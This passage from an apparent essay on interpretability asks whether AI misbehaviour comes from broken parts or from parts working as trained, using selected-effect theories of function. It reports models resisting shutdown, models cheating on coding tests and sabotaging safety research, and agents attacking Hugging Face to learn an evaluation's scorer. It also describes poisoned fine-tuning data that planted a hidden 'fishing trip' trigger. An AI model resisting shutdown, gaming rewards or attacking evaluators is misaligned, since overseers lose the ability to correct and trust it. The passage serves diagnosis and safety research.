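One commenter objected that "ambiguity" misses what is worrying. In the commenter's view, the model worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it reach a goal, and merely gave more weight to explicit instructions. Longer training on difficult tasks could strengthen that reasoning, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that might help a model reach its goal. A reply distinguished resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a general tendency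 to seek survival. The experiment fits the narrower explanation and leaves open whether the general tendency also exists. The commenter answered that the narrower reasoning is already the dangerous kind, since it can arise in almost any task.

Both sides can therefore agree that nothing in the model has to be broken. Reinforcement learning rewards finishing tasks, so a strong tendency to finish them could be working as trained even when it interferes with a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not examine the training, but their method is useful for diagnosis because they looked for changes that would have different results depending on which explanation was right.

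Palisade's clarified instructions did not eliminate shutdown resistance, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried both in the same environment. Palisade later reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put standing instructions there. A model that resists shutdown under one wording and complies under another is still a risk to its users.

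The same distinction between an action and its motive arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The testing organisation METR reported that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Evidence that separates the diagnoses

Developers who suspect a fault can look at the training record and run new tests. The table gives the result to expect under each diagnosis.

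| Evidence | A part is broken | The parts are working as trained |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | The part did better before, and training still favoured what it did | The behaviour grew while training rewarded it |
| Training data and rewards | Little or nothing rewards the behaviour | Many examples reward it, or reward something that produces it |
| Inputs like those in training | The part fails even there | The behaviour is most common there |
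| More of the same training | The error shrinks | The error persists or grows |
| Changed data or objective | No special effect, unless training repairs the part | The error shrinks |

Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's method can stay much the same through training while the components that carry it out change. If a head copies names at one checkpoint but not at a later one, another head may now be doing the copying, so researchers should check whether the whole circuit got worse before they call the first head broken.

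The search of the training data has to include indirect rewards. Training rewarded Anthropic's models for cheating on coding tasks, not for sabotaging safety research, so a search of those tasks for examples of sabotage would have found none. OpenAI's audit of the goblin habit was easier because the rewarded answers contained the goblin words.

Dubiński and colleagues show why test inputs should resemble the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. None were when the user mentioned a road trip instead. The model also did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness, which is further evidence against general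 damage.

Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations produced a larger effect. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were misaligned when instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was already 22.3%. Random damage would be unlikely to follow the format of the training data so closely. However, a broken part that the network uses only for code could produce the same pattern, so researchers should also check whether the training data rewarded something that would explain it.

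More of the same training can give a misleading result. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment stopped rising once nearly every answer cheated, because the answers then all earned the same reward and the updates were close to zero, as in the earlier example of eight correct answers to a sum. Cheating was still rewarded as much as before, so a developer would be wrong to take the plateau as a sign that training no longer supported it. Dubiński and colleagues also found that misalignment on some questions peaked at a middling share of insecure code and then fell, although the average rose steadily.

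Changing the training data can also make a problem look fixed when it isn't. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code. The new training had made the behaviour rarer without removing whatever produced it. Developers would have to repeat the tests with those cues before concluding that they had fixed the problem.

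The clearest test is to retrain from the same starting point with one thing changed. Jose and Stastny did this by fixing the flaws in their tests and keeping everything else the same. The models then had no way to cheat and did not become more misaligned. Retraining the largest models is expensive, so developers may have to retrain smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training.

### Whether talk of functions is idle

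None of these tests requires the word "function". An investigator can say that a circuit lets familiar names suppress refusals, that training strengthened it under certain conditions, and that a penalty for wrong guesses would weaken it. If she can also predict what each remedy would do, she has everything she needs to choose one. Calling the circuit sound or broken seems to add nothing. Paul Davies, who denies that natural traits can malfunction, could accept every result in the table.

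The objection has a stronger version. A frozen network's answers depend on its weights and its input, not on how it got the weights. Its response to further training depends only on its present state and what the training program does. So anyone who fully understood the network as it is now could predict its future without knowing its history.

The first reply is that nobody understands a large network this well, and evidence about its present parts often fits several explanations. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether circuits reproduce a model's errors, point out that using an explanation to remove a failure does not by itself show why the failure happened. The history of a part can narrow the options. If training data consistently rewarded guesses about familiar people,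 researchers have a reason to test familiarity as a cause first.

History also matters for predictions about other networks. Two companies could have identical models that cheat on tests. One model learned to cheat because its training rewarded cheating, while the other got the same weights through an extremely unlikely file corruption. Every experiment would give the same result for both models, and the same edit to the weights would fix both. But the first company's next model will probably cheat too unless the company corrects its tests, while the second company only needs to replace the file.

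The objector can answer that the history of training is causal evidence like any other, so an investigator can still leave out the word "function". This is right, and it is almost what selected-effect theorists claim. On their theory, a circuit has the function of suppressing refusals for familiar names if training kept it because it did that. An investigator who explains why training kept the circuit, and says whether it can still do what it was kept for, has described its function and whether it is broken without using either word.

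The vocabulary of function and malfunction still helps to separate whether a behaviour is unwanted from whether a part has stopped doing what training kept it for. People can confuse these questions even when they forecast the model's behaviour well. A developer who knows only that her model misbehaves may call it broken and fine-tune it until it passes the standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues' recipe model would have passed those tests. If its developer had asked what training favoured, and on which inputs, she would have looked at the fish recipes and then asked the model about fishing.
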